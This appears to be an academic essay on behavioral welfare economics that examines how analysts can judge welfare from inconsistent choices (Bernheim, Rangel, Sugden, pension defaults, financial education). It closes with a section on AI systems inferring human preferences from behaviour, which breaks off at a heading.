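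Another rule would favour simple decisions, such as one-off choices between two options, on the grounds that people understand them better. But P* can contain a cycle if the analyst uses only choices between pairs. The rule is more convincing when there is evidence that complexity causes choices to be inconsistent. For example, if the order of a list affects choices among three or more options but not between two, Bernheim would be willing to rely on the choices between two.

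An analyst might instead follow whatever a person does most often. In the impatience model, a person applies the extra discount β to a trade-off between periods t and t + 1 only when period t arrives, and weighs the two periods without it at every earlier date. Counting dates therefore favours the patient view. But counting how often she actually faces each kind of decision may favour the impatient view, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between the two counts.

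### Misperceived options

Bernheim and Rangel are more confident about discarding choices people make when they misperceive their options. American visitors to Britain are sometimes killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. We can call this a mistake without an elaborate theory of what the visitors want, because they think they are choosing to cross a clear road when that option is not available.

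In another example, someone chooses x when he hears the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we trust the choice of x. We would also trust it if an eye doctor certified that he was blind, or if a brain scan showed damage to the circuits that process vision. In each case, we use the evidence to identify which choice he made with the relevant information, not to judge whether x is better than y.

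Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that are not suspect. A situation is suspect if the person probably failed to take in available information because of a lapse of attention or memory, a bad forecast, or slow learning.

The rule doesn't help when nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia or very young children. Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose judgment is sound. They admit that this is paternalism, and it can go wrong if the condition also changes how the person feels. Someone paralysed by an anxiety attack may need different things from someone who is calm. The analyst would then have to predict what a person with sound judgment would choose if she had the same feelings, and that prediction would be only loosely based on choices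 people have actually made.

### Direct and indirect judgments

Bernheim later turned this rule into a general account of when to overrule people. A direct judgment concerns outcomes that a person cares about for their own sake, while an indirect judgment concerns the things that lead to those outcomes. For example, Norma misremembers what is in two boxes. She chooses the yellow box, which holds pears, over the red box, which holds apples, because she expects the yellow box to hold bananas. If fruit is all she ultimately cares about, her ranking of bananas, apples and pears is a direct judgment, and her only mistake is her indirect judgment about the boxes.

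This is a case of characterization failure, and in Bernheim's account a choice is a mistake only if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's understanding of her options, or of what they lead to, conflicts with information available to her.
2. She would choose another of the available options if she understood them correctly.

The second condition is necessary because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma also likes pears better than apples, she has picked the right box despite her bad memory. Neither condition refers to true preferences, so the definition isn't circular. The analyst only needs to know that Norma had forgotten the pears and that she would have taken the red box if she had remembered them. He doesn't have to discover that she was expecting bananas.

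Bernheim maintains that economic research has never shown a direct judgment to be wrong. If Norma knows what apples and pears are like and thinks she is better off with apples, an analyst who disagrees simply has a different idea of a good life. In 2021 he argued similarly that a person who gives in to temptation is still exercising her will, and that critics who call this "weakness of will" usually disagree with her aims. On this account, the woman's choice of a Mars bar is a mistake only if she has misunderstood something about it.

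People can misjudge their own future behaviour. For example, someone might spend freely this month because she wrongly expects to start saving next month. Bernheim imagines a machine that copies her way of choosing exactly. We show her what the machine will do, tell her that it will make all her later decisions, and ask what she wants to do now. The machine will choose as she would have, so nothing has objectively changed. If she now spends less, her earlier choice rested on a false forecast, and the analyst can discard it without taking a view on how impatient she ought to be.

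The account is less clear when we ask what people ultimately care about. Bernheim allows that Norma may want certain states of mind and value fruit only as a means to them. In that case, even her choice between an apple and a Mars bar is an indirect judgment, and a wrong guess about how she will feel an hour later could count as characterization failure. He replies that people usually know what familiar foods are like, and that research finds defects of judgment only in limited areas. That reply is reasonable for apples, but people may have little idea how the outcome will feel when they make a decision they face only once or twice, such as having a child or moving abroad. For such decisions, the analyst could end up discarding most of the choices he observes.

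### How to tell whether someone has misunderstood

The dispute with Sugden is mainly about complicated investments. In an example of Bernheim's, one asset pays the proceeds of $10 invested at 6 per cent a day, compounded daily for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. The two are the same apart from rounding, since $10 × 1.06¹⁵ is about $23.97, but someone who forgot about compounding would expect only $19 from the first. If an investor will pay more for the second, Bernheim would discard the choice she made when the asset was described by its interest rate only if she also failed a test on compound interest. Sugden again objects that neither description is more correct than the other.

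Bernheim agrees that a difference in transparency is not enough to show a mistake. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) explained that it creates a presumption of one, and the analyst then has to look at what people understood. In his 2021 comment on Sugden's book, Bernheim suggested a test with money at stake. Norma may be willing to pay to learn the final payout when she sees only the rate of return, but she may be unwilling to pay to learn the rate when she sees the payout.

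This is a good answer to Sugden's point about the two descriptions, because it lets Norma show which one she needs. If she would pay to learn the payout but not the rate, the payout matters more to her decision, whether or not she tried to calculate it. But the test can miss the people with the worst misunderstandings, because an investor who is sure that the asset will pay $19 has no reason to pay to learn the payout.

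Bernheim describes other ways to detect a misunderstanding. Researchers can track people's eyes to see whether they reach the bottom of a list, or ask factual questions, such as what Norma thinks is in the yellow box. They can also listen to what she says afterwards. If she opens the box and says only that she wishes she had taken the apples, she may just have changed her mind, but if she says she had forgotten about the pears, she has identified the error. If a pedestrian says "I thought it was safe to cross", and he waits for traffic whenever he looks both ways, we have good grounds for calling his step into the road a mistake.

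Sometimes an experimenter can remove the opportunity for error. A gambler who thinks that tails is "due" after a run of heads will bet less on heads. Bernheim proposes renaming the two sides of the coin after each round without telling the gambler which is which. The objective odds and payoffs stay the same, but the gambler can no longer base his bets on past results. The analyst can use these bets instead of the original ones, without working out exactly what the gambler believed.

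It is harder to tell whether extra information corrected a misunderstanding or just drew attention to something. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she has passed a physics test. She recalls passing 70 per cent of her earlier science tests, but the true figure is 90 per cent. When reminded of this, she will pay up to $80, so Bernheim concludes that refusing the security at $70 would cost her $10. Yet a reminder of past success might also make her more confident than the figure warrants. Bernheim raises a similar worry about a study of sales taxes by Raj Chetty and colleagues, in which shoppers bought less when labels included a tax they already knew about. Researchers could check by giving the same reminder to people who already remember their record correctly. If these people will also pay more after the reminder, it does more than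 correct a memory.

The analyst also has to decide who explains the options. In an example of Bernheim's, Norman knows little about finance and otherwise saves nothing for retirement, but advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would persuade him to save 10 per cent of his income. After working through the decision with a neutral expert, he would save 8 per cent, and would choose 10 per cent over nothing if those were his only options. Bernheim would rely on the choices Norman makes with the expert, and conclude that the advertisements are better for him than no intervention. Nobody has to decide how much Norman ought to save, but somebody must decide which facts the expert explains and when Norman has understood enough. Norman may choose differently if the expert dwells on poverty in old age rather than on the holidays he would give up to save.

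### What brain data can add

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economists should do without evidence from the brain. They say economic models predict choices and do not describe the brain, so findings in neuroscience cannot refute the models. In their view, welfare analysis concerns what people would choose, and economists should not take on the therapist's task of improving people's aims.

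Bernheim and Rangel can accept much of this, because they use evidence other than choices only to decide which choices to respect, and every evaluation still has to agree with some of the person's own choices. An economist who may ask whether the room was dark has little reason to ignore a brain scan that gives the same information. But activity in a part of the brain associated with reward is much harder to interpret than a scan that shows blindness, which is an unusually easy case.

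Bernheim gives an example of how two people can agree on a model of behaviour and still disagree about welfare. Suppose people choose the option with the highest score s among those whose score u passes some threshold. Norman thinks u measures well-being and s measures how much an option stands out, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. Norma thinks it is the other way round, so people take the best of the options they notice. Both predict the same choices.

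Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out what researchers would need in order to get from brain data to a conclusion about welfare. The route passes through a model of how people decide. One such model for addiction gives a person the utility

λu_L + (1 − λ)u_S,

where u_L reflects her long-run interests, u_S her short-run ones, and λ the weight on the long run. Seeing a cigarette might lower λ for a while. She learns from the prediction error, which is the difference between how well things turned out and how well she expected them to turn out:

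r + γV′ − V.

Here r is the reward she has just received, V is what she expected beforehand, V′ is what she now expects from the future, and γ is her discount factor. In conditioning experiments, the activity of dopamine neurons behaves much like this quantity. The neurons fire in bursts when a reward is unexpected. Once an animal has learned to expect the reward, the bursts occur at the cue instead, and activity dips if the reward fails to come.

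Zhu argues that such data can inform welfare judgments only under four conditions:

1. The signal reliably measures the quantity in the model, across different tasks and people.
2. Researchers have ruled out rival models with different implications for welfare, or they openly acknowledge them.
3. They state their standard of welfare and defend it separately.
4. They explain how a policy would use the evidence, including how it would deal with privacy, fairness and uncertainty.

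Zhu applies these conditions to Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales by date of birth. Young people may smoke because cues trigger them to act against their long-run interests, or they may be following a consistent plan, as in Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction. According to Zhu, both accounts can predict the same uptake, the same response to expected price changes and the same stated wish to quit. But they imply different prediction errors, so brain data could in principle tell them apart. Existing studies can't yet do this because they mostly measure how smokers react to images and other cues, or how nicotine affects animals, rather than what happens when a teenager buys cigarettes. The government's assessment of the law used no brain measurements.

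Even perfect measurements would not establish that an economist should judge welfare by u_L. In Zhu's model, a cue shifts weight from one set of interests to another, and Bernheim could regard that as a change in the smoker's direct judgment, which he would respect. In Bernheim and Rangel's 2004 theory of addiction, by contrast, drugs disrupt the system that learns which cues predict rewards, so a user who sees a cue expects more from the drug than it will deliver. Bernheim would discard a choice based on that false forecast. For his purposes, then, researchers need to find out whether cues change what smokers want or what they expect, and general evidence that cues affect the brain does not distinguish between the two.

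### Whether economists can avoid value judgments

An analyst who overrules people's choices only for characterization failure has already made the value judgment that a person who understands her options is the best judge of her own life. Someone who thinks health matters whatever people say about it will disagree, and testing whether people understand their options won't settle the disagreement. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that economists can't avoid such value judgments and should state them openly. In their view, even the line between a relevant feature of an option and a mere frame primarily reflects the economist's own picture of the decision.

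Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also doubt that Bernheim's definition identifies mistakes clearly enough. Medical evidence suggests that people who want to protect their health should not drink alcohol, and they ask whether everyone who drinks is therefore making a mistake. Bernheim could answer that a drinker who knows and accepts the risks is not making one. But many drinkers have only a vague idea of the risks. The definition doesn't specify whether drinkers must know the actual figures to count as informed, or only that alcohol is bad for them, so the analyst has to decide.

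Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would rather study errors than start from a definition of welfare. They count a choice as an error if the person made it in one context and does not accept it when she considers it from another. They aim to help her notice what is influencing her, so that she can decide whether to allow it. On their account, she must accept the influence as well as be aware of it, since someone may know that a display tempts her, wish that it didn't, and still give in.

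This proposal leaves more of the decision to the person, but it is hard to apply when a person's own judgments conflict. Joe may decide against the cake when he looks in the mirror, then reject that judgment when he is back at the counter. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev accept that each point of view depends on its context. If Joe never settles on one, the economist has to choose between them or, much as Bernheim and Rangel would, leave the matter open.

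Economists who study impatience often decide which choices are mistakes, and they usually favour patience. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suspect that this reflects the economists' own preferences. Bernheim makes the same complaint more bluntly, wondering whether successful workaholics simply believe everyone else should be more like them. He accepts that addiction is a problem because there is specific evidence of a malfunction, but denies that this evidence discredits every choice that favours the present.

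Bernheim and Rangel suggest that when people disagree about whether to trust a choice, the analyst can mark it as provisionally suspect, say why, and work out the welfare ranking with and without it. Critics can then see whether their objection changes the ranking and, if it does, look for evidence about what the person understood. For the two descriptions of the $24 asset, that evidence may be a short arithmetic test. For the apple and the Mars bar, the person may not have misunderstood anything, in which case both choices stay in the analysis.

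## How much can be concluded without true preferences?

If both snack choices stay in the analysis, P* doesn't rank the apple against the Mars bar, so an employer deciding which to stock gets no answer. In his 2018 book, Sugden called the advice to live with such ambiguity "rather unhelpful". Bernheim replied that analysts can still put upper and lower bounds on what a policy is worth to people, and that these bounds can be a useful guide. In correspondence with Bernheim in 2020, Sugden said he regretted the remark, especially since he accepts in his own book that a cost-benefit analysis might start from imprecise preferences and arrive at imprecise measures of cost and benefit.

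How useful the bounds are depends on where a person's choices conflict. In an example from Bernheim, Norma always takes an apple if she can, and takes an orange only if there is nothing else. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on the frame. P* ranks five of the six pairs of fruit, so the analyst knows that she gains from trading an orange for any other fruit, and is unsure only about swapping a pear for a banana. When the conflicts come from impatience, they can cover most of the comparisons that matter.

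### Saving and impatience

In the previous section's model of impatience, δ is the ordinary discount for each period of delay and β the extra discount on everything in the future. Let U(C) be the value that a person gives to a plan of consumption C in the first period. To find out what P* ranks, Bernheim and Rangel also define a harsher measure, which applies the extra discount again for every period of delay:

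W(C) = u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + ….

According to their Theorem 4, C′ P* C″ holds exactly when W(C′) > U(C″). The theorem covers every way of arranging the decision, from one binding commitment to a long series of steps, and assumes that the decision maker correctly foresees her later choices.

Suppose that β is 0.8, δ is 0.95, and utility equals the amount of money. For $100 paid two periods from now, U is 0.8 × 0.95² × 100 = $72.20 and W is (0.8 × 0.95)² × 100 = $57.76. A payment now has the same value on both measures. P* therefore ranks a payment now above the $100 if it is more than $72.20, below the $100 if it is less than $57.76, and does not rank the two if it is between those amounts.

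An offer of $60 now shows why. If she has to commit herself today, she chooses the $100, which is worth $72.20 to her. Suppose instead that she can take the $60 today or wait and then choose between $77 next period and $100 the period after. Next period, she will value the $100 at only 0.76 × 100 = $76, so she will take the $77. Today, that $77 is worth 0.76 × 77 = $58.52 to her, so she takes the $60. Her choices conflict, because she could have had either the $60 or the $100 in both cases.

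The unranked range widens quickly as the delay grows:

| Delay before the $100 | P* ranks a payment now lower if it is below | P* ranks a payment now higher if it is above | Dividing line if only δ counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | $76.00 | $76.00 | $95.00 |
| 2 periods | $57.76 | $72.20 | $90.25 |
| 5 periods | $25.36 | $61.90 | $77.38 |
| 10 periods | $6.43 | $47.90 | $59.87 |

P* does not rank $100 in ten periods above $10 now, although she would choose the $100 without hesitation in a single binding decision. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if the periods are short, the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement. For example, suppose each period is a day, β is 0.95 and there is no other discounting. P* then does not rank $100 in five days against any immediate amount between about $77 and $95. For $100 in a year, the unranked range runs from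 less than a thousandth of a cent to $95. Sugden's original complaint is fair here, because an analyst who counts every choice can conclude almost nothing about saving for old age.

Many economists use the long-run criterion instead, which discounts by δ alone and treats β as a bias. It gives the figures in the last column of the table and a definite answer for every pair of payments. Bernheim doubts that the patient view is always better, and cites the popular wisdom that nobody on their deathbed wishes they had spent more time at the office.

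The two standards can also contradict each other. P* ranks $80 now above $100 in two periods, because she takes the $80 however we arrange the decision, but the long-run criterion ranks the $100 higher. This conflict depends on when the model starts. If she could also decide one period earlier, she would choose the $100, because β would then reduce the value of both payments (0.8 × 0.95 × 80 = $60.80, against 0.8 × 0.95³ × 100 = $68.59). Including that earlier date raises the upper end of the unranked range from $72.20 to $90.25, which is the long-run figure. This removes the contradiction, but P* then leaves more comparisons unranked.

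Another common standard is unanimity among a person's dated selves. Economists who use it usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. Bernheim and Rangel point out that leaving all consumption to the last period is then always optimal, because any other plan would be worse for the last self. This is true even if β is 1 and the person is perfectly consistent. Under P*, by contrast, the ambiguity disappears as β approaches 1.

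### What a narrower set of choices can settle

The coherence rule keeps only single binding decisions, so it excludes the step-by-step decision in which she took $60. That leaves her first-period commitment, in which she would choose the $100 over any payment below $72.20. The unranked range therefore shrinks to a single cutoff at $72.20.

Theorem 11 extends this to saving from a fixed sum. Suppose she has $100 to spend over three periods, with no interest, and her utility in each period is the square root of what she spends. As before, β is 0.8 and δ is 0.95.

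| Plan | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She commits herself in period 1 | $47.6 | $27.5 | $24.8 |
| She decides afresh each period | $47.9 | $33.0 | $19.1 |
| Best plan by the long-run criterion | $36.8 | $33.2 | $30.0 |

If every choice counts, all three plans are welfare optima. P* excludes some plans, such as spending $80, $10 and $10, but it is little help in deciding how much to save. Under the coherence rule, the first plan is the only optimum.

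That plan divides money between periods 2 and 3 in the same proportion as the long-run plan, so the two differ only in how much she spends in period 1. If period 1 is short, an analyst can therefore give nearly the same advice as someone who uses the long-run criterion, without claiming that β is an error. The analyst still has to justify ignoring decisions that people make step by step, which is how most people save.

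### Default contributions to pension plans

Bernheim's main evidence that P* can guide policy comes from 401(k) plans, retirement accounts that American employers offer. Employers often match part of what a worker pays in, and they set a default contribution for workers who make no choice. Changing the default greatly affects how much people save.

In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011) used data on newly eligible workers at three companies, before and after each company changed its default. In their basic model, a worker switches away from the default if the gain from her ideal contribution is at least as large as the cost of switching. They estimated both from where contributions cluster. Clustering at the highest contribution that the employer matches shows how strongly workers respond to the price of saving, and clustering at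 the default shows how costly they seem to find switching.

About 40 per cent of workers behaved as if switching cost them nothing. For the rest, assuming a salary of $40,000, the implied cost averaged more than $3,200, with a median above $2,200. It is hard to believe that anyone would give up thousands of dollars to avoid filling in a form. Bernheim and colleagues therefore considered four other explanations:

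- workers put off the decision and know that they will keep doing so;
- they put it off because they wrongly expect to deal with it soon;
- they do not pay attention; or
- the default acts as an anchor that changes how much they want to save.

In the first three models, workers give much more weight to the cost of switching in some frames than in others. Bernheim and colleagues assumed the weight could differ by a factor of about a hundred, so a cost of $3,200 in one frame might be only $32 in another. Even so, the best default hardly depends on which figure the analyst uses.

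In the model where workers foresee their own delay, suppose Ann and Bob have the same default. Ann keeps it and is $500 worse off than she would be with her ideal contribution. Bob switches and behaves as if switching cost him $40. Their combined loss is $540 if the analyst counts switching costs in full and $500.40 if he counts only a hundredth of them. The totals are close because the people who incur the cost are mostly like Bob, for whom it is small. Ann may behave as if switching would cost her thousands, but she never incurs that cost. In the model of inattention, changing the frame raises or lowers estimated welfare by about the same amount at every default, so it has little effect on which default is best.

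In these three models, the best default is usually the highest contribution that the employer matches. If the match is generous, a default of zero could cost workers 2 per cent of their earnings or more. An analyst can reach this conclusion without deciding which choices reveal true preferences. An earlier study by Carroll and co-authors assumed that workers' long-run preferences were the true ones.

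If the default acts as an anchor, the implied cost of switching falls to an average of $54, with a median of $37, and the model fits the data slightly better. But the welfare effects are highly ambiguous if the analyst counts every choice. If the analyst counts only choices made without an anchor, the default makes little difference to workers' total welfare, and the best default is zero because higher defaults cost employers and the government money.

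Bernheim and colleagues find anchoring the most plausible of their explanations. To fit the data with a realistic switching cost, the first model requires a β of about 0.01, far below the usual estimates. The second requires workers to be repeatedly almost certain that they are about to act. Bernheim later used the finding that the best default hardly depends on the frame to show the strength of the method, but this finding comes from the models that he and his co-authors found less convincing. Their calculations also cover only the choices that each model describes, and they accept that counting other inconsistent choices would add to the ambiguity.

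Some policies create new ambiguity about welfare. Suppose an employer lets workers commit a day in advance to making an active choice. Workers who foresee their own delay would often commit, then face a burden that seems enormous when the day comes. An analyst who relies on their choices in advance would conclude that the commitment helps them, while one who relies on their choices on the day would conclude that it harms them. But if workers delay because they wrongly expect to act soon, letting them commit removes nearly all of their losses, whichever frame the analyst uses. The case for offering the commitment is therefore stronger for people who do not foresee their own delay.

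### People who follow the default

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck study framing without settling on one explanation for its effects. They start with people who choose the same option under every frame. Suppose 50 out of 100 employees join a pension plan if they have to sign up, and 90 join if the employer enrols them automatically. If automatic enrolment never leads anyone to opt out who would otherwise have signed up, then 50 would join either way, 10 would stay out either way, and 40 follow the default.

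Of the 60 people who choose consistently, five in six prefer to join. Applying that share to the other 40 requires assuming that people who follow the default have similar preferences to those who do not, and they may not. For instance, those who most want to save may be the most likely to sign up when they are not enrolled by default. P* ranks joining above staying out for 50 people and below it for 10, and leaves the two unranked for the other 40. This is a problem for policy because the default matters most for those 40, whose behaviour it changes.

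Goldin and Reck's later work on defaults (2022) separates real costs from apparent ones. In their model, as Manski and Sheshinski (2023) describe it in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, a person behaves as if every option except the default carried an extra cost. Some fraction of this cost reduces her welfare, and the rest is a mistake.

Suppose a worker would gain $200 from a different pension plan but behaves as if switching cost $250, so she keeps the default. If the whole cost is real, making her switch would leave her $50 worse off, but if none of it is real, she would be $200 better off. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot infer from it how much of the cost is real. But switching is good for her if less than 80 per cent of the cost is real, and rough evidence might be enough to establish that even if the exact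 share is unknown.

The model assumes that she has a stable ranking of the plans and that the default does not affect this ranking. If the default also changes which plan she wants, as an anchor would, the $200 gain is uncertain and the 80 per cent threshold no longer applies.

### Does financial education reduce mistakes?

Higher test scores or savings after a course in financial education don't show that participants make better decisions, though people often judge courses by these measures. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022) measured mistakes directly. They used pairs of investments with the same payoff, one described in a complicated way and the other simply, like the investment at 6 per cent a day and the plain promise of $24.

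Suppose Norman would pay up to $18 for the $24 when the description is simple, but only $12 when he has to work it out from the interest rate. If we trust the first figure, the complicated description can cost him up to $6. At a price of $13, for example, he would turn down something worth $18 to him and lose $5. If q is his valuation with the simple description, p his valuation with the complicated one, and every price in a range of width R is equally likely, his expected loss is

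(q − p)² / 2R.

With prices from $0 to $24, this comes to 36/48, or 75 cents.

Because the gap is squared, a course can correct people's average valuation without reducing their losses. Suppose Norma also values the simple version at $18 but already understands compound interest, so she values the complicated version at $18 too. A stirring lecture on the power of compounding leads each of them to pay $6 more for the complicated version. Norman now values it correctly, but Norma overpays by $6, so their combined loss is the same as before.

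Bernheim reported something similar from an early version of the study. The main course clearly improved participants' understanding of compound interest, and they said they used what they had learned. They also valued the complicated investments more highly, which should have offset the usual tendency to underestimate compounding. Yet their total welfare did not rise. They had changed their behaviour in response to the motivational parts of the course, not the explanations, so they raised their valuations whether or not those valuations had been too low.

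In the published study, Ambuehl and colleagues compared a course with practice and feedback to one without. The two looked equally good by test scores and by the direction in which behaviour changed, but only the first reduced the average severity of errors. An employer relying on the usual measures would have had no reason to pay for the practice sessions.

The comparison assumes only that choices made with the simple description are a better guide than the others, which Sugden disputes. It needs no theory of how people value time or risk. Bernheim points out that the method can work even if the simple choices vary with context. If Norman valued the plain $24 at $17 in one context and $19 in another, the analyst could calculate his loss at both figures and check whether the same course performed better each time. Bernheim is not much interested in the size of the losses, since few people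 ever face such an investment. He argues that if a course does not improve these simple decisions, it is unlikely to improve harder ones, except by accident.

### Lightbulbs

Energy-efficient lightbulbs can save people money, but few people bought them when they were new. Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky tested whether this was because shoppers did not know the cost of electricity or did not think about it. Their sample was 2,620 survey participants in the United States, according to *The Lightbulb Paradox*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. In one experiment, participants chose between efficient and traditional bulbs at a series of prices. Some then received information about running costs and chose again.

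Allcott and Taubinsky assume that people's informed choices show what they truly prefer, and they measure the size of the mistake by how much information changes what people would pay. They conclude that moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs might make people better off, but that inattention and lack of information are not enough to justify banning traditional bulbs.

The case against a ban depends less on true preferences than the case for a subsidy does. Suppose an efficient bulb costs $3 more than a traditional one. A shopper would pay $1 extra for it before seeing the information and $2 extra afterwards. She chooses the traditional bulb both times, so it ranks higher under P* for her, and banning it would make her worse off by either valuation.

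Another shopper would pay $1 extra for the efficient bulb before seeing the information and $4 extra afterwards. A subsidy of $2.50 would lead him to buy it even without the information. If the analyst discards his uninformed choice, the bulb is worth $4 extra to him, which is more than the extra $3 it costs to provide, so the subsidy has corrected a mistake. If both choices count, its extra value lies between $1 and $4, and we cannot tell whether it is worth the cost. To defend the subsidy, the analyst has to show that the shopper misjudged the running costs the first time, and rule out that the information simply made energy costs more prominent. The analyst does not have to show that the shopper's preferences are consistent in general.

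### How often people err and how much it costs them

Many experiments in behavioral economics measure how often a change of frame alters people's choices. Manski and Sheshinski argue that this does not tell us how much harm inconsistent choices do. If u* is the utility of a person's best option and u(i) is the utility of option i, the expected harm is

Σ [u* − u(i)] × (the probability that she chooses i).

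A common mistake can matter less than a rare one. If 40 per cent of people make a mistake that costs them $2, the average loss is 80 cents. If 2 per cent make one that costs $500, the average loss is $10.

Manski and Sheshinski apply this to Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problem, in which most people's choice depended on the wording. The gamble saves as many people on average as the certain programme, so someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors loses nothing by choosing either one. The experiment is strong evidence that wording affects choices, but it doesn't measure what anyone loses as a result.

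Even a large error of judgment may be harmless. Suppose a doctor should recommend treatment if a patient's risk of disease is above 10 per cent. If she thinks the risk is 60 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, she still makes the right recommendation, but if she thinks it is 9 per cent when it is really 11 per cent, she makes the wrong one. Manski and Sheshinski show that the importance of such errors depends on how often they put the believed and actual risks on opposite sides of the threshold, not on how large they are.

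Their formula uses a person's actual utility, so an analyst who does not believe in true preferences cannot apply it directly, but he can still measure a conflict in money. If someone values a mug at $3 in one frame and $7 in another, then acting on one valuation loses her at most $4 as judged by the other. If the two values are $3.00 and $3.10, she can lose at most 10 cents, however often the frame changes her choice.

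Manski and Sheshinski assume that everyone has a stable utility function. The January 2026 version of their paper lists several applied studies that also assume people have an actual utility function but measure it with error, including work by Allcott and Taubinsky, Goldin and Reck, and a 2025 paper by Allcott and co-authors. But Manski and Sheshinski do not think this assumption is enough for economists to identify the best policy. A planner would also have to know how preferences vary across the population and how each person's choices depart from their preferences.

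Suppose a planner knows that medical treatment A would work for 60 per cent of patients and treatment B for 50 per cent. He is deciding whether to prescribe A for everyone or let patients choose between the two. If at least one treatment works for every patient and they all choose well, the success rate will be 100 per cent. If they choose as badly as possible, only those for whom both treatments work will recover, which could be as few as 10 per cent. Manski had earlier proved that the range from 10 to 100 per cent cannot be narrowed using only the success rate of each treatment. Prescribing A gives 60 per cent, which is within that range, so the planner cannot tell which policy is better.

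The planner could make progress by finding out how well patients choose. Suppose instead that exactly one treatment works for each patient, A for 80 per cent and B for the rest. If patients who do not choose well pick at random, free choice beats prescribing A for everyone only if more than 60 per cent of patients choose well. A planner who assumed this share without measuring it could name the best policy, but his confidence would rest on the assumption. Bernheim and Taubinsky recommend looking for policies that do well under a range of assumptions about behaviour, which an analyst can do whether or not he believes in true preferences.

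## AI systems that infer what people want from their choices

Designers of AI systems also try to infer what people want from their behaviour. A video site predicts which clip a viewer will choose next, and developers train chatbots on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace such methods to revealed preference in economics. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in line with what people value. Many alignment researchers represent a person's values by a utility or reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and try to estimate that function from the person's behaviour.

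### Choosing with random error

Nobody always picks what she likes best, so these researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often, with some random error. In the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(b × U(c)),

where U(c) is the option's expected utility and b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If b is zero she chooses at random, and as b grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. For two options x and y, the formula implies

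ln[P(x) / P(y)] = b × [U(x) − U(y)].

The left-hand side is the log-odds of x, which is positive if she takes x more often than y. The estimating program, or learner, can therefore calculate the difference in utility from how often she takes each option.

Suppose a diner takes cake rather than fruit 90 per cent of the time when the cake is in front, and 40 per cent of the time when the fruit is in front. With b set at 1, the log-odds of cake are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 under the first display and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 under the second. The formula has no term for the display, so we need to add one:

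log-odds of cake = preference for cake + effect of the display.

The learner must now infer three unknowns (her preference and the effect of each of the two displays) from only two observations, so it needs a further assumption to determine them.

| Assumption | Preference for cake | Effect of cake in front | Effect of fruit in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| The displays shift choice equally in opposite directions | 0.90 | +1.30 | −1.30 |
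| Fruit in front has no effect | −0.41 | +2.60 | 0 |
| Cake in front has no effect | 2.20 | 0 | −2.60 |

Every row reproduces the two percentages exactly. Under the first assumption, the diner prefers cake and would choose it 71 per cent of the time if the display had no influence. Under the second, she prefers fruit. An assistant ordering her lunch would therefore choose cake or fruit depending on which assumption it made. Observing a thousand more lunches would make the percentages more precise but give no reason to favour one row over another.

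Leaving the display out of the model doesn't help, because the inferred preference then depends on how often the canteen puts the cake in front. If the cake is in front on half the days, she takes cake 65 per cent of the time overall, and the learner infers a preference for cake (0.62). If it is in front on only one day in ten, she takes cake 45 per cent of the time, and the learner infers a preference for fruit (−0.20).

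Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but repeated errors do not. Suppose a man means to go to bed at eleven but watches videos until one, ten nights in a row. If the learner's model has people making the wrong choice one time in five, those ten nights are about a million times more probable if he prefers to stay up than if he prefers to sleep ((0.8/0.2)^10). The learner will assign a probability close to 1 to his wanting to stay up, and that probability will rise with each night he fails to do what he intended.

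### Any preferences fit any behaviour

In the cake example, the learner could at least assume that the diner was trying to get what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer if it doesn't know how rational a person is. They describe her by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The policy π specifies what she does in every situation. The planner contains all of her reasoning, biases and errors. The learner looks for a pair that satisfies

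p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows a person's policy π perfectly, so it can predict everything she will do. Even then, every reward function R fits her behavior, because we can pair R with a planner that outputs π whatever the rewards are. The learner therefore can't rule out any reward function without an assumption about the planner.

They give three simple pairs that fit any policy. Take someone who, like Joe in the cafeteria, always chooses whichever dish is in front:

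- **Rational:** the dish in front is worth 1 to her and the other dish 0, and she always takes the better one.
- **Anti-rational:** the dish in front is worth −1 and the other dish 0, and she always takes the worse one.
- **Indifferent:** both dishes are worth 0, and she follows a habit that has nothing to do with what she wants.

An AI assistant should hand her the front dish if the first reading is right and the back dish if the second is. If the third is right, it doesn't matter which dish the assistant hands her.

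Researchers already knew of two milder kinds of ambiguity. Doubling every reward changes neither behaviour nor the ranking, so this ambiguity is harmless. A person's behaviour in one environment may also fit several reward functions, but if she always acts optimally, the learner can resolve this by watching her in other environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward, however, may remain no matter how many environments the learner observes.

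A system that infers the wrong reward function could serve a person very badly. Regret is the difference between the best result the system could have achieved, judged by the person's reward function, and the result it did achieve. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and co-authors, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a system does, some reward function gives it at least half of the greatest possible regret. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the system cannot rule that one out.

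### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

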